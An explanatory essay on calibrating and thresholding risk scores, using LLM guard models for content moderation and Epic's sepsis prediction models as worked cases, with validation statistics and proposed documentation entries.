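A provider may withdraw a model. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, will end the service after 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another one, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Sites that block comments scoring above 0.8 can't assume the same threshold will work with a replacement. If they have kept old comments with their moderators' decisions, they can score those comments with the new tool and choose a threshold by comparing the scores with the decisions.

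### Language models as moderators

Guard models are language models that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers, so that an application can block harmful content. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They took the probabilities each model gave to "safe" and "unsafe", or similar labels, and normalised them to sum to one. They left out commercial moderation services because the scores from those services can't simply be read as probabilities.

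All nine models were poorly calibrated. For users' requests, the average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Llama Guard. For chatbots' answers, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Calibration error varies widely between the datasets behind these averages. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. An ECE that high almost certainly means the model confidently classified many of those requests as safe. Because HarmBench contains only harmful requests, it can't be used to test whether the model scores them above harmless ones. If harmless requests scored even lower, the application could catch the harmful ones by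 lowering its threshold, but if both scored about the same, no threshold would separate them.

Overconfidence, which Liu and colleagues emphasise, can't explain most of WildGuard's ECE on requests that attackers had disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards. On these requests, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% and an F1 score of 92.8%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful requests that a model catches with the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and a value of 92.8% is possible only if the model is right at least 86.6% of the time. Overconfidence can contribute at most 13.4 percentage points to the ECE, because a model can't be overconfident by more than its error rate. The remaining 21.5 points or more must come from predictions that were right more often than their confidence implied. If an application had sent WildGuard's uncertain cases to human moderators, they would have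 spent much of their time reviewing correct decisions.

Liu and colleagues also tried to recalibrate the models. Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on one small dataset, helped slightly in most cases. A second method, which needs no labelled data, gives the guard model a blank input, measures the model's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe", and divides that bias out of every later prediction. The table gives the ECE for two of the models.

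| Model and requests | Original | Temperature scaling | Blank-input correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, HarmBench | 30.3% | 29.4% | 14.8% |
| Llama Guard 2, OpenAI's dataset | 13.7% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| WildGuard, HarmBench | 6.3% | 8.2% | 0.1% |
| WildGuard, OpenAI's dataset | 33.8% | 32.4% | 58.7% |

The blank-input correction greatly improves calibration on HarmBench, where every request is harmful, but makes it much worse on OpenAI's dataset, where many texts are harmless. Llama Guard 2 gives a blank input a 98.9% probability of being safe, or odds of about 90 to 1. The correction divides this out, which multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 90 for every request, so a 5% probability of being unsafe becomes 83%. With two labels, the correction never changes the order of the requests, so it works like assuming a different base rate of harmful requests without measuring it.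 Liu and colleagues recommend the correction for users' requests because of its average results, but those averages depend on how many of the test sets contain mostly harmful requests.

Some errors came from what the score measured rather than from its scale. Liu and colleagues asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge a chatbot's answer, but replaced the answer with a blank, which can't be harmful. On average, the third version gave the blank a 62.9% probability of being safe when the request was safe and 16.4% when it was unsafe, so its score for the answer partly reflected the request. An application that relied on this score would tend to block a chatbot for politely refusing a dangerous request, and recalibrating the score could not fully separate the effect of the answer from that of the request.

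### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that gives every patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic said the score indicated "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis". This wording doesn't make clear whether a score of 6 means a 6% chance of sepsis.

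In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6 or more before sepsis began.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
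| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were true. Choosing 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the cases, and about 7% of the alerts would have been true. An alert was only 1.9 times as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without, so it provided about as much evidence as a single defective part in Jaynes's machine example.

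The model was also badly calibrated, but its main problem was ranking, which recalibration would not have fixed. Its AUROC was 0.63. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but also raised many more false alarms. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the independent studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. It reports that Epic's own tests had suggested a value between 0.76 and 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the same threshold of 6 in two county emergency departments. There the model caught only 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were true.

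Comparing models by their share of true alerts can mislead hospitals. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older alert for emergency departments that went off when a model gave a probability of at least 0.05. Only 5.8% of its alerts were true, half the share for Epic's model in Michigan. But it caught 76.4% of cases and gave a false alarm for only 4.7% of other patients, so its alerts had a likelihood ratio of 16, compared with 1.9 for Epic's. Its share of true alerts was lower because severe sepsis was much rarer among its patients, with an implied base rate of about 0.4%, compared with nearly 7% in Michigan.

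### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model first. For each health system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

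| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | False alarms among patients without sepsis | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new model ranked patients better than the old one at every site, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed more of its cases, and with Michigan's 14, Emory would have had far more false alarms. Each hospital can correct this failure of scale by setting its own threshold. Michigan's false alarms are largely a failure of ranking, because no threshold that catches 60% of the cases there can do better than 17%.

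Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local adjustment at three hospitals near Boston. They point out that the score is not an absolute probability, and their results confirm it. At 25, the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, 14.5% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. If the scores were percentage probabilities, at least 25% of those patients would have had it.

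Even the 14.5% overstates how often the alerts are right, because each hospital stay is counted once, at its highest score, while a doctor sees the scores as they arrive. Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether patients with a score of 25 or more developed sepsis in the next eight hours. By this measure, only 4% of the alerts were true, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

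Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 study because muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, although it didn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which mutes a later, correct one. A hospital could avoid some of this by letting an alert through if the score has risen well above the level that triggered the last one, though neither study tested this rule.

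### What the documentation of a score should state

A hospital can act sensibly on a sepsis score of 25 only if it knows where the number comes from. The score's documentation might include the following entries (the details are invented).

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Sepsis by a named clinical definition within eight hours of the score |
| Population | Adults in the emergency department and on general wards of four named hospitals |
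| Base rate | Sepsis followed 0.8% of the scores |
| Calibration | Scores of 20 to 30 preceded sepsis 4% of the time, January to June 2026, model version 2.1 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | No score before the first blood count; not tested on transplant patients |

The predicted event needs a precise definition because reasonable people define sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher from the 2021 study said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used a definition based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The second version uses a clinical definition that requires doctors to have ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. Untreated sepsis therefore doesn't count, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help its own prediction count as correct. Wong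 and colleagues discuss this risk in their 2026 study and note that recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely.

The accuracy of alerts varies between patient groups even within one hospital. Tuttle and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 25, fewer than 1% of patients under 34 without sepsis got an alert, compared with 32% of those over 69. The alerts also missed almost two thirds of the sepsis cases in the younger group. A single false-alert rate for all adults would be too low for a geriatric ward and too high for a student clinic.

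A hospital that knows the base rate can adapt a probability to its own patients or work out how much evidence an alert provides. About one alert in four was true at both Oregon and Emory, but Oregon's patients had sepsis almost twice as often. An alert at Oregon therefore provided less evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 5 compared with about 10 at Emory.

The date of calibration shows how old the evidence is. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on data from 2013 to 2015. The Michigan study tested it on patients from 2018 and 2019. Treatment and record-keeping can change a lot in that time. The date should come with a version number, because calibration results for one version may not apply to the next. The date in the name of OpenAI's moderation model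 identifies a version, but developers can't tell from it when anyone last compared the model's scores with outcomes.

Finally, users need to know what happens when the input is missing or unlike anything in the training data. Epic recommends ignoring the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. This advice is useful, but in Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria during that hour, before the model could give a usable score.

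OpenAI's moderation model handles missing input less safely. It can't check images for harassment, hate or several other categories, and for an image without text it returns a score of exactly 0 in each of them. The image in the forum post with a violence score of 0.35 has a 0 for harassment and for hate, which the model didn't check, and 0.0003 for self-harm instructions, which it did. A program that reads only the scores would treat the zeros as the most confident results. OpenAI lists the unsupported categories in its guide and reports which kinds of input each score covers, so a developer who checks this information can tell an unchecked category from a low score. An empty field would be safer than a 0 because a program couldn't read it as a low score.
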